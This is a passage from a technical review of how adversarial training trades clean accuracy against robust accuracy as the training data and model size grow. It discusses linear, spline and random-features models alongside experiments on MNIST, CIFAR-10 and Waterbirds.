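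The right-hand column shows the benefit when standard training is also well regularised. The inputs have equal variance in all directions, so the average error of ridge regression or ℓ2 adversarial training does not depend on the direction of θ₀. We can therefore treat θ₀ as a random Gaussian vector with variance 1/d per coordinate. Ridge regression with the matching penalty then computes the posterior mean, which has the lowest expected squared error of any estimator. Adversarial training can therefore at best equal ridge regression, whatever the budget and sample ratio.

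In this model, then, adversarial training does not achieve lower clean error than well-tuned ridge regression. The argument does not extend to an ℓ∞ budget when θ₀ is sparse, because a method that favours sparse solutions can beat ridge regression.

### Subsets of digits and photographs

Tsipras and colleagues had already run the corresponding experiment on deep networks. They trained on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which contains selected ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. On small subsets of MNIST, adversarially trained networks had higher clean accuracy than standard ones. This advantage shrank as the subsets grew, and eventually the standard networks became more accurate. On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, the advantage on small subsets was much less pronounced.

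They explained the advantage as a form of data augmentation, in which the worst perturbation of each image acts as an extra, difficult example. This helps most when examples are few and a good classifier would ignore such perturbations. Javanmard and colleagues cite these curves as agreeing with their formula. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review of conflicts between ethical requirements for AI systems, repeats the pattern as a general rule that robustness to attacks may raise accuracy on small datasets and is likely to lower it on large ones.

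In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set and on subsets as small as 1,250 images, a fortieth of the total, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Adversarially trained networks had higher clean error than standard ones, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew, contrary to the regression prediction that it should widen. Adversarial training could do slightly better only with 100 images, a five-hundredth of the data, and at such sizes all the networks performed poorly.

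The gap was still large on the full training set. Standard training gave 95.2% clean and 3.5% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 87.3% and 45.8%. Both networks classified every clean training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one did the same for every attacked training image. For a budget of 8/255, a later paper by the same group lists the robust accuracy of standard training as 0.8%, with the other three figures unchanged.

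Adversarial training raised clean error by almost eight points on the full CIFAR-10 training set, although these networks have far more parameters than the set's 50,000 images. In the linear model, the input dimension is also the parameter count, so one could read the prediction as saying that adversarial training lowers clean error whenever parameters outnumber examples. On that reading, it should have helped on the full training set too.

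### The disagreement on MNIST

On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on between 120 and 60,000 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Adversarial training lowered clean error, most of all on the smallest subsets, and with more data the two methods converged to the same small error. The regression prediction that adversarial training helps when data are scarce therefore holds on MNIST in both papers, but the prediction that it hurts when data are plentiful holds only in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, where it lowered clean accuracy on the full set by about two points at the same budget.

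Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the fall to training that had not converged. With Xavier initialisation, which scales each layer's random starting weights to the layer's size, their adversarial training converged faster and did not reduce clean accuracy. Their network reached 91% robust accuracy. The initialisation did not affect standard training.

A result from Tsipras and colleagues supports this explanation. At the same budget, their mixed training, which left half of each batch unperturbed, reached 99.17% clean and 89.51% robust accuracy, compared with 97.37% and 89.92% for full adversarial training. The same network can therefore be almost as robust with far fewer clean errors. If unfinished training caused the difference, then the sharp bend in the MNIST curve between budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, one of the better matches between deep networks and the infinite-data formula, is also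 weaker evidence for that formula.

Neither paper reports tuning the standard networks' regularisation separately for each small MNIST subset. Such tuning removes the whole benefit of adversarial training in Gaussian regression, and it might remove some of the benefit on MNIST.

### Why fitting perturbations can take more data

To explain the shrinking penalty on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a regression problem with a single input x. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance ε above or below one. The true function is a staircase that rounds x to the nearest whole number, and the observed responses are its values plus noise. An adversary can move an input only within ε of its whole number, which doesn't change the rounded value. The true function is therefore both accurate and robust, so this problem lacks the conflict between accuracy and robustness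 that exists in Gaussian regression with unlimited data.

The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, with a penalty on curvature. Given 40 examples, nearly all at whole numbers, standard training fits a straight line. The line passes through the staircase at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, so it predicts most new inputs well. Adversarial training requires the curve to be flat around every training point, so the curve must bend repeatedly, and its predictions are badly wrong on steps where it has no data.

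With 25,000 examples, the training set covers every step, and adversarial training gives the lower clean error because it also gets the rare offset inputs right. The gap in clean error thus shrinks with more data and eventually changes sign, in the opposite direction to Gaussian regression. Both training problems are convex, so the result can't come from either method getting stuck in a poor solution. It also can't come from a poorly tuned baseline, because Raghunathan and colleagues chose the strength of the curvature penalty separately for each method and sample size.

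When the staircase was made flat, so that the true response was zero everywhere, adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size. With few noisy examples, standard training may fit a line with the wrong slope. A curvature penalty does not discourage this, because every straight line has zero curvature, but requiring flatness around each training point does. The benefit disappears when the responses have no noise.

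The flat staircase shows that adversarial training can still reduce clean error when the standard method is well regularised, if the adversarial perturbations carry correct information that the regulariser lacks. On this account, MNIST resembles the flat staircase because a simple function would be enough to classify digits robustly, while CIFAR-10 resembles the sloping one because classifying photographs robustly would take a complicated function. The analogy is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how complicated the learned functions were.

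### A linear model with the opposite trend

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that linear regression can also produce the harm, so the staircase does not establish that CIFAR-10 behaves differently because deep networks are nonlinear. The paper studied regression with noiseless responses and more parameters than examples, using the shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly. Instead of using the usual worst-case loss, it added correctly labelled extra points to the training set and required an exact fit to those as well.

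Their smallest example has three coordinates. The true vector is (1, 0, 0), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with response 0. The shortest vector that fits this data exactly is the zero vector. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct response of 1, changes the shortest fit to (½, ½, 0), which is closer to the truth in the first coordinate but further from it in the second. Clean error falls from 1 to 0.5 if both coordinates have variance 1, but rises to 2.75 if the second instead has variance 10, because errors in that coordinate then count ten times as much.

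Fitting extra correct points never raises clean error in this model when all input directions have equal variance, because the norm that training minimises then matches the norm that measures the error. When the variances differ, training can fit a perturbation by placing weight in a high-variance direction, where mistakes add more to clean error. Even then, the extra points do not raise clean error once they and the original points together span the whole input space, because the fit is then the true vector.

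This partly reconciles the two trends. Javanmard and colleagues assumed inputs with equal variance in all directions, where fitting such points does no harm. Natural images are closer to the unequal case, where fitting them can do harm at small sample sizes, but the harm disappears with enough data. However, the theorem does not predict the CIFAR-10 curve. It leaves out label noise and assumes an exact fit to every extra point, while the regression formula describes a tradeoff between fit and length.

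On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues again found that the gap in clean error shrank as they added labelled images. When they trained instead on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy on the full dataset rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy therefore depends on the type of perturbation as well as the amount of data.

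Unlabelled images can narrow the gap. In robust self-training, a standard network labels extra images, which are then added to the original data for adversarial training. The 2020 paper proves that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this procedure never gives a higher clean error than standard training. On CIFAR-10 with small budgets, it gave lower clean error than standard training at every sample size, but the standard networks in that comparison had no extra images. With all the labelled data and the same unlabelled images, self-training reached 91.8% clean accuracy with adversarial training at 8/255 and 96.4% without it.

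### When more data widen the gap

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that the clean-error penalty can also grow with the training set. They studied two Gaussian classes with opposite means and a linear classifier whose weights must lie between −W and W. The loss is the negative margin, −y(x·w), so the best weight for each feature does not depend on the other features.

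Standard training sets each weight using only the average of y times the feature over the training set. The weight is W if this average is positive and −W if it is negative. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget ε does the same when the absolute value of the average exceeds ε, and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

With very few examples the average is mostly noise. Standard training picks the wrong sign almost as often as the right one, so adversarial training loses little by dropping the feature. As examples accumulate, standard training picks the right sign more often, while adversarial training still drops the feature much of the time, and the gap widens. Its later course depends on how ε compares with the true mean μ of the feature:

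- If ε is below μ, the average will eventually exceed ε almost every time. Both methods then choose the same weight, and the gap closes.
- If ε is above μ, adversarial training almost always drops the feature in the end, and the gap keeps growing towards a positive limit.

For a budget ε below μ, the gap stops widening after on the order of (σ/μ)² log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) examples, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature. If the budget is just below μ, the gap can therefore keep widening until the number of examples is large. A budget above μ lets the adversary move the centre of one class past the midpoint between the classes, so the perturbations can again change the true label.

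In this model, adversarial training never has a lower clean loss than standard training, even with a single example. Because the loss is linear, a weight with a random sign lowers the loss on some training sets as much as it raises it on others. Noise therefore does not change the average loss, and shrinking the weight to reduce noise does not lower it. Under squared error, noise always raises the expected loss. When Chen and colleagues simulated regression with one Gaussian input, adversarial training did far better than standard training with very few examples, but worse as they added more. With a single example, least squares divides the response by an input that may be close to zero, so its expected error is infinite. The initial advantage disappeared when they drew inputs from a distribution whose smallest value was 1.

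The theorem concerns an unusual loss, not the error rate, so it cannot predict accuracies. It does show that the gap can change direction as training data are added. The CIFAR-10 results would fit a curve that starts slightly below zero at about 100 images, becomes a penalty somewhere before 1,250, and shrinks from there. A budget below μ produces the rise and fall, and Gaussian regression produces the initial benefit, but none of the models discussed here has been shown to produce the whole curve.

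### Robust error when the attack aims at the signal

Adversarial training minimises the error under attack, so one would expect it to give lower robust error than standard training at any sample size. In Gaussian regression, shrinkage does lower robust error when data are scarce. At n/d = 0.5 and a test budget of 0.5, the minimum-norm exact fit has a robust error of about 4.4, compared with 2.0 for a predictor that ignores its input. Shrinking the noisy estimate reduces both its norm and its clean error, and robust error increases with both.

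*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) describes a linear classification problem in which the opposite happens. The label y is +1 or −1. The first coordinate of the input is yr/2, which determines the label, and the other d − 1 coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by at most ε. If ε is below r/2, the attack cannot change the sign of that coordinate, so the sign still matches the true label. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate could therefore make no errors, with or without an attack.

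Training has to find this classifier from n examples, where n < d − 1. The analysis assumes that training returns the maximum-margin vector, which is the unit vector that puts the worst-classified training point as far as possible on the correct side. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this direction when a linear rule can separate the classes.

Each unit of weight on the first coordinate, which carries the signal, adds r/2 to the margin without an attack, and r/2 − ε when the adversary perturbs the training set with budget ε. Weight on the noise coordinates also adds margin. In high dimension the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so a suitable combination of them classifies all the training points correctly by memorising their noise. When σ = 1, this combination adds about γ = √((d − 1)/n) per unit of weight. The maximum-margin vector divides its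 weight between signal and noise in the ratio (r/2 − ε) to γ.

On a new input, the memorised noise is useless and only adds randomness to the output. A training adversary makes the signal less valuable for gaining margin but cannot touch the noise coordinates, so training shifts weight from the signal to the noise. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the robust error is approximately

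Φ( −(r/2 − test budget) · (r/2 − training budget) / γ ).

Setting the test budget to zero gives the clean error. The clean and robust errors both rise with the training budget. The table compares standard training with adversarial training at a training budget of 4.5, for r = 12, σ = 1 and d = 10,000. Its robust errors are for a test budget of 4.5.

| n | Clean error, standard | Clean error, adversarial | Robust error, standard | Robust error, adversarial |
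|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 39% | 39% | 47% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 26% | 26% | 44% |
| 200 | below 0.001% | 10% | 10% | 37% |

With 50 examples, γ is about 14.1. The ratio of signal weight to noise weight is 6 to 14.1 under standard training and 1.5 to 14.1 under adversarial training, so the correlation between the learned and true vectors is 0.39 with standard training and 0.11 with adversarial training. Adversarial training raises robust error by 18 percentage points at n = 50 and 27 at n = 200, but by only 8 at n = 10, where standard training also hardly learns the signal. Clarysse and colleagues also found in their simulations that the harm shrinks at very small n.

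The theorem holds for finite samples and does not rely on a proportional limit. Whenever n is below d − 1, a larger training budget raises the robust error with probability one. The error sizes have probability bounds. At n = 50, γ lies within about 1.4 of its approximate value with 95% probability, which puts the clean error between 0.2% and 1% for standard training and between 24% and 28% for adversarial training.

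The result depends on the direction of the attack. In this example, a budget of 4.5 moves an input three quarters of the way to the true class boundary. An ℓ2 budget lowers the margin of every vector of length 1 by the same ε, so adversarial training would return the same classifier as standard training. The theorem does extend to ℓ1 budgets below r/2, which limit the sum of all coordinate changes, because the adversary again does best by using its whole budget on one coordinate.

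### Masks, lighting and motion blur

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks under what they call directed attacks, which remove visible information about the object. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversary could place a 2-by-2-pixel black square anywhere in the image. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on subsets of different sizes and tested it against every possible position of the square. Adversarial training gave higher robust error than standard training when there were few training images, but lower robust error when there were many.

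The other main experiments used Waterbirds, photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. One adversary could darken or brighten the bird, and adversarial training against it raised robust error when the training set had fewer than about 200 images. Another could apply motion blur to the bird. Adversarial training against blur hurt with 20 images but helped with 50.

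The networks also showed the mechanism the linear model predicts. Robust error is at most the clean error plus the share of inputs on which the attack changes the prediction. In the Waterbirds experiments with 20 images, adversarial training slightly lowered this share but raised clean error by more. On CIFAR-10, a more thorough search for the worst mask position during training raised the final robust error, as expected if the mask then covers more of the useful signal.

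Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the harm from adversarial training. Every experiment used the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest robust error on held-out images, and the harm remained with early stopping.

The linear theorem explains why adversarial training hurts with few examples but not why it helps with more, since within the theorem's range (n below d − 1) adversarial training never lowers robust error. The experiments also provide little evidence about the small pixel perturbations used in most research on deep networks. At 8/255 on the full CIFAR-10 training set, standard training leaves a robust accuracy of at most a few per cent, below the 10% that a network giving the same answer for every image would reach, so adversarial training can hardly do worse. The reversal can occur only under an attack that standard training partly withstands, as in the linear example,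 where the standard classifier trained on 50 examples still classifies 74% of attacked inputs correctly.

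## What more data does to an adversarially trained model

More data changes both the adversarially trained model and the standard one, so the gap between them doesn't show how the adversarially trained model changes on its own. Two theoretical results seem to give opposite answers about how it does. For Gaussian regression, Javanmard and colleagues proved that as n/d grows, adversarial training approaches the best combinations of clean and robust error that any linear predictor can reach. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied a linear classifier and concluded that more data can raise its clean loss, and that under a strong adversary the loss never comes back down.

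### Convergence to the frontier in regression

In the regression theorem, the test budget is fixed and the training budget varies. Each training budget produces one model with a pair of errors, and these pairs form a curve. At a finite n/d, the curve cannot pass below the Pareto frontier. Under the theorem, every point on the frontier has a training budget whose two errors converge to that point when n and d first grow at a fixed ratio and the ratio then grows.

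The proof uses the fact that, with many examples per dimension, the average worst-case training loss approaches its expected value, which is minimised by a shrunken copy of θ₀. The frontier consists of such copies, ranging from θ₀ to 0.52θ₀ when signal and noise both equal one and the test budget is 0.5. Training budgets between 0 and 0.5 cover this whole range, so the theorem doesn't require larger ones. A training budget of 0.25, for example, gives a clean error of 1.05 and a robust error of 1.84. The theorem doesn't establish whether the errors at a fixed training budget decrease as they approach their limits.

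### A classifier that stops using its feature

Min and colleagues used the same classification model as Chen and colleagues, with two Gaussian classes, bounded weights and the negative margin as the loss. One feature is enough to show the effect. Let its mean be μ for the class y = 1 and −μ for the other, let its standard deviation be σ, and let the weight w lie between −1 and 1. Write u for the average of yx over the training set. An adversary with budget ε lowers every margin by ε|w|, so the training loss is

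−wu + ε|w|.

The best weight is 1 if u is above ε, −1 if u is below −ε, and 0 if u is between them. Since u is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n, the expected clean loss is −μ times the difference between the probabilities of the weights 1 and −1. The table gives the results for μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.2.

| n | Weight 1 | Weight −1 | Weight 0 | Clean loss | Robust loss at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
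| 1 | 46% | 14% | 40% | −0.32 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 42% | 1% | 57% | −0.41 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 33% | 0% | 67% | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 16% | 0% | 84% | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first few examples help because they make the wrong sign unlikely. After that, more data mostly brings u closer to its true value of 1. This value is below the budget, so training sets the weight to zero more often. The clean loss is lowest at n = σ² ln((ε + μ)/(ε − μ))/(2εμ), which is 4.0 here. Zero is the correct solution to the robust problem, because a weight of 1 has an average margin of 1 without an attack and −0.2 with one. More data therefore lowers the robust loss in every row, while the clean loss rises from the second row on.

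The clean error rate also rises. With 100 independent features of this kind, it is about 0.1% at n = 4, 3% at n = 100 and 49% at n = 1,000, by which point training has usually dropped every feature.

Min and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Under a weak adversary, more data always lowers the clean loss. Under a strong adversary, whose budget is at or above every feature's mean, the loss eventually starts rising and never falls again. Under a medium adversary, whose budget is slightly below the means, they report a double descent, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again.

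The medium regime does not follow from their model as stated. Their proof uses a formula that gives a weight of −1 when u lies between 0 and ε. For u = 0.8 and ε = 1.2, a weight of −1 has a training loss of 2.0, compared with 0.4 for a weight of 1 and 0 for a weight of 0. With the correct weight, the clean loss falls at every n whenever the budget is below the mean of every feature. The formula comes from Chen and colleagues, whose results it affects less because it exactly doubles the gap to standard training without changing where the gap rises and falls.

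A double descent can still occur when the budget lies between the means of two features. Suppose we add a second feature, with mean 1.21 and standard deviation 1, to the one in the table. The total clean loss is then −0.92 at n = 1, −1.02 at n = 4, −0.72 at n = 400 and −1.02 again at n = 10,000, and it approaches −1.21 as n grows. The loss rises as training drops the weaker feature. It falls again once there are enough examples to establish that the stronger feature's mean is just above the budget. The closer that mean is to the budget, the more examples this takes.

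In this model, a larger training set hurts because it gives a more accurate estimate of a feature that is too weak to survive the attack. In the published version, Min and colleagues suggest that it hurts by giving the adversary more data to corrupt. That cannot be the reason here, because the adversary lowers the average margin by ε|w| however many examples there are.

### Both results in one regression model

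Gaussian regression shows the same effect, so the conflict does not come from the choice between regression and classification. Take ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 again, and let g be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. A small step away from θ = 0 lowers the training loss only if the length of g exceeds ε times the average of |yᵢ|. In the proportional limit, the length of g is √(1 + 2d/n) and the average of |yᵢ| is 2/√π. Adversarial training therefore returns the zero vector whenever

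ε ≥ (√π/2) · √(1 + 2d/n).

At a training budget of 1, this happens once n/d reaches 7.3. With fewer examples, the noise makes g longer, and training still returns a vector that points partly towards θ₀. The next table gives numerical solutions of the model's limiting equations for two fixed training budgets, with the test budget equal to the training budget in each case.

| n/d | Clean error, budget 0.5 | Robust error, budget 0.5 | Clean error, budget 1 | Robust error, budget 1 |
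|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 3.32 | 1.65 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.09 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| Unlimited | 1.23 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With more data, both errors fall at a budget of 0.5. At a budget of 1, clean error rises by a fifth while robust error falls by almost a third. This is consistent with the frontier theorem, which concerns the best pairs of errors over all training budgets, whereas the classification result concerns clean loss at one training budget. A model trained at budget 1 is off the frontier for a test budget of 0.5, which the models in the theorem reach with smaller training budgets.

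Min and colleagues saw the same switch in simulations of regression with one input. For a standard Gaussian input, more data lowered clean error at a budget of 0.6 and raised it at 0.8. For an input equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5, the switch came between 4 and 7. They suggest that the attack is less effective on the Poisson data because distinct inputs are at least 1 apart. A simpler explanation is that the Poisson input is larger. Its typical size (root mean square) is 6.4, so in units of input size the switch lies between about 0.6 and 1.1, close to the Gaussian range of 0.6 to 0.8.

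### Rising loss, rising error and the budget they require

The linear loss is unusual, so Min and colleagues looked for the effect under other losses. In one simulation, a classifier labels each example by whether its single Gaussian feature is above a threshold, and training minimises the number of errors under attack. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, more data lowered the clean error rate from the third example on at attack budgets up to 0.5, and raised it at budgets above 1. At budgets between 0.7 and 1, the error rate rose and then fell as data was added, so the medium regime does appear here.

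The rise at large budgets has a similar cause to the rise in the linear model. With unlimited data and a budget of 1.2, a threshold at zero is wrong on 58% of attacked inputs. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong on only 50%, with or without an attack. More data moves training towards this constant classifier.

The support vector machine that Min and colleagues trained, a linear classifier with the hinge loss, is weaker evidence. It had two features, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and its clean loss rose with more data at a budget of 0.7. They took this to suggest that in more complicated models, even an adversary weaker than the signal can make more data harmful. But they measured the hinge loss, which depends on the length of the weight vector as well as its direction. At any budget below 1, unlimited data lead by symmetry to equal positive weights on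 the two features, which give the lowest possible clean error rate for these classes, about 8%. The rising loss therefore reflects a shorter weight vector, and the error rate must reach its minimum in the limit of unlimited data.

Their other theorem concerns the error rate itself, in what they call the Manhattan model. The inputs lie in N columns, each with one point of the positive class at height μ and one of the negative class at height −μ. The classifier is a step function that separates the points above it from those below, and among equally good functions training picks the one closest to zero. With no training data, the function is zero everywhere and the classifier makes no errors.

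Suppose now that the training set contains the positive point of some column. To protect that point against an adversary with budget ε, the function must drop to μ − ε in that column. If ε exceeds 2μ, this is below the negative point, which the classifier then labels positive. Each new column in the training set thus adds one error, and the expected error rate is

½(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

With 100 columns, this is 0.5% after one example and 32% after 100, and it tends to 50%. If ε is below 2μ, the clean error is zero at every sample size.

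The harm in this model begins only when the perturbation budget exceeds the distance between opposite classes. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found this distance to be at least 6.8 times the usual budget. Min and colleagues concede that perturbations in practice do not usually exceed the signal, and say they include the strong regime mainly for completeness. But a single feature can be weaker than the budget even when images of different classes are far apart.

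### Why robust learning needs more examples

Research on deep networks has mostly focused on how much data a robust classifier needs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple Gaussian model, robust learning can take far more examples than standard learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. They reported a similar gap on image datasets and attributed at least part of the difficulty of robust training to this gap.

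Later papers disagree about the size of this gap. Min and colleagues say the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, while *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives ε²√d/log d for an ℓ∞ attack. A direct calculation supports growth of about √d. It uses two classes whose means are +1 and −1 in each of d coordinates, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation d^(1/4), and a linear classifier whose weights are the average of yx over the training set. At d = 3,072 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the accuracies are as follows.

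| n | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 98% |

One example gives about 84% clean accuracy at any large d, but 50% robust accuracy takes about 0.19√d examples, which grows with the dimension. Each coordinate of the average contains signal and noise, and an ℓ∞ adversary can exploit the weight that comes from either. Averaging more examples reduces the noise. The adversary's budget of 0.5 is below the mean of every feature, so here more data improves both clean and robust accuracy.

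*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs a more extreme case. Each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. One further coordinate reveals the label but is so small that an attack can erase it. A standard classifier uses the small coordinate and is always right. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but finding it requires learning the rule, and the training examples give no information about combinations they don't contain. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 23 dimensions, which allow about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so any algorithm's robust accuracy is below 51% on average over the possible rules.

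CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. The same paper splits the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the 512th together hold about 2% of the variance. A standard network given only these reached 85% test accuracy, but the robust network's guaranteed accuracy was 9%, no better than guessing. The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance but generalise poorly, and a standard network given only these reached 43% test accuracy. Adding the low-variance components doubled standard accuracy to 86% but raised robust accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

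Robust training on photographs therefore has to give up some easily learned features, much as the linear classifier drops features weaker than the budget. In the strong regime of the Gaussian model, this leaves no useful features. Photographs have other features that a robust network can use, but learning them takes many images.

### More images for a network of fixed size

The scaling experiments in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* varied the number of training images and held the architecture fixed. They used an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14) and trained longer on smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of guaranteed robust accuracy, which reached about 62% with the full set. Training longer on a fixed number of images helped much less, with diminishing returns.

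Robust accuracy also grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, except where the curves flattened. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it barely rose at first because the smallest subsets left the network near chance. On MNIST, it eventually levelled off because little error remained.

The paper tentatively explains this by the distance from a test image to its nearest training image. Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that, as the training set grows, this distance shrinks as if the images filled a space of about 28 dimensions, so doubling the set reduces it by about 2.4%. If robust accuracy depends on this distance, each further gain of the same size requires another doubling. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ images to bring the nearest neighbour of a typical test image within a distance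 of about 1.

The experiments extended the training data beyond 50,000 images with up to a million CIFAR-10-style images that Wang and colleagues (2023) had generated with a diffusion model. Robust accuracy kept rising, but for networks of fixed size the gains eventually diminished. At five points per doubling, the 4.3 doublings from 50,000 to a million images would raise robust accuracy from 62% to about 84%. The best network of this type in the comparison, which another group trained with its own million filtered images, reached 78.1%. The generated images' lower quality may explain part of the shortfall, and a larger network might make better use of them. Classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of each input continued to improve with the generated data.

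These networks are not adversarially trained, so their scaling curves are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. The direct evidence on extra images is less controlled. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Carmon and colleagues' network, trained with additional unlabelled images, is about six points more robust than MadryLab's ResNet-50. But the two also differ in architecture, training and test attack, so this gap does not measure the effect of the extra images. At the same budget, Raghunathan and colleagues found that clean accuracy was 4.5 points higher with self-training on unlabelled images than with labelled images alone.

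### Whether more data has ever hurt a deep network under adversarial training

Min and colleagues state that more data also harms adversarially trained models in realistic settings such as MNIST. They cite experiments by Tsipras and colleagues and by Raghunathan and colleagues, which compare adversarial with standard training. A standard network that improves faster can overtake a robust one while both accuracies rise, so being overtaken is not evidence that more data made the robust network worse.

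More training images did not raise the clean or robust error of an adversarially trained network in any of the deep-network experiments discussed here, and a limited search found no others in which they did. Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training with mask attacks was harmful on small training sets and helpful on large ones, the opposite of what a strong-adversary regime would suggest. Deep networks do not always benefit from more data, however. Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained without an adversary can get worse with more data over some range of sample sizes.

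The linear models predict that, under a strong enough adversary, more training images will raise clean error and lower robust error at the training budget, as the network moves towards giving every image the same answer. This prediction appears to be untested on deep networks at the perturbation budgets where it should apply. At the usual budget of 8/255, CIFAR-10 networks classify about 80% or more of clean test images correctly, so they are far from giving every image the same answer. A proper test would train one architecture on nested subsets of the training set at a fixed, very large budget, and record clean and robust error separately.

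## Why more parameters raise robust error in random-features models

In a linear model, each added parameter adds an input coordinate that an attacker can perturb. According to Hassani and Javanmard, earlier studies had found that adversarially trained linear models get worse as they become more overparameterized. But linear models do best with fewer parameters than examples even without an attacker, so those studies could not isolate the attacker's effect.

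*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* notes that random-features models allow the number of parameters to vary independently of the input dimension. Hassani and Javanmard used these models to isolate the effect of the parameter ratio N/n on robust error.

### A linear target and a frozen first layer

The data come from the same Gaussian regression model as before, with a true vector β of length 1 and noise of variance τ². The network f(x) is a sum of N terms θ_ℓσ(w_ℓ·x). Its frozen random vectors w_ℓ have length 1, so each w_ℓ·x is a standard Gaussian. The activation σ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π) is the ReLU, shifted down so that its average over these Gaussian inputs is zero.

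Adversarial training uses the squared loss and an ℓ2 budget ε, with no other penalty on the weights. The attacker has the same budget at test time. The results hold in the proportional limit, with N/d and n/d held fixed. A network that always outputs zero is a useful baseline because its clean and robust errors are both 1 + τ² at every budget.

### The attack as a penalty on the input gradient

The ReLU is flat below zero and has slope 1 above it, so the network's response to a perturbation depends on which features are active (those with w·x positive). In high dimension, a perturbation of fixed length switches few features on or off, because it can't have a large inner product with many different random directions at once. The proof shows that features near their switching point and features that the perturbation moves far together make up a vanishing share of the total.

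Within the attacker's budget, the network is therefore almost linear around each input. Its slope there is the input gradient, the sum of θ_ℓw_ℓ over the active features. As in linear regression, the best attack moves the input by ε along the gradient or directly against it, and the worst-case loss becomes

(|y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖)².

The length of the gradient replaces the length of the parameter vector. The approximation error is at most of order log(d)/d^(1/6), which shrinks very slowly, from about 2.1 at d = 100 to 1.4 at d = 1,000,000. The proof alone therefore gives little assurance that the approximation is accurate at practical sizes.

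The gradient depends on x, but its length is nearly the same for almost all training inputs. A random input activates about half of the features, so the average gradient is v = ½(θ₁w₁ + … + θ_N w_N). Which half is active varies between inputs, and this variation adds ¼‖θ‖² to the squared length. In the limit, the squared length is

G² = ‖v‖² + 0.25‖θ‖².

### Gaussian features with the same covariance

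The next step removes the nonlinearity. For a standard Gaussian z, the shifted ReLU equals ½z plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and has variance ¼ − 1/(2π), about 0.091. Hassani and Javanmard replace the remainder in each feature with independent Gaussian noise of the same variance. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi had suggested this approach in 2020, based on similar results for training without an attacker.

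The replacement preserves the covariance of the features. To show that it also preserves the error, Hassani and Javanmard swap the training examples one at a time and prove that each swap changes the minimum training loss by a negligible amount. No single weight is large enough to matter, so by a central limit theorem, the network's output on a new input is approximately Gaussian under either set of features. Existing versions of this result did not cover the ReLU's kink or the attack term, so Hassani and Javanmard extended it to both.

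The clean error is then

s² = τ² + ‖v − β‖² + 0.091‖θ‖²,

and the robust error has the same form as in linear regression:

s² + 2√(2/π) · εGs + ε²G².

The network can thus predict labels on new inputs only through its linear part, v. The remainder adds error when there is no attack and extra slope when there is one. On the training inputs, however, the remainder can help reproduce the labels, including their noise, because training fits θ to those labels.

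This leaves a min-max problem with Gaussian data, and the comparison theorem used for linear regression applies to it. The calculation is harder because the features are correlated and the attack penalty is more complicated, but it again ends in a min-max problem with five scalar variables.

### How the errors change with width

Numerical solutions of the limiting equations show how clean error and gradient combine. The table uses n/d = 3 and noiseless responses, so a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

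| N/n | Clean error, ε = 0.5 | Gradient length, ε = 0.5 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 | Clean error, ε = 1 | Gradient length, ε = 1 | Robust error, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
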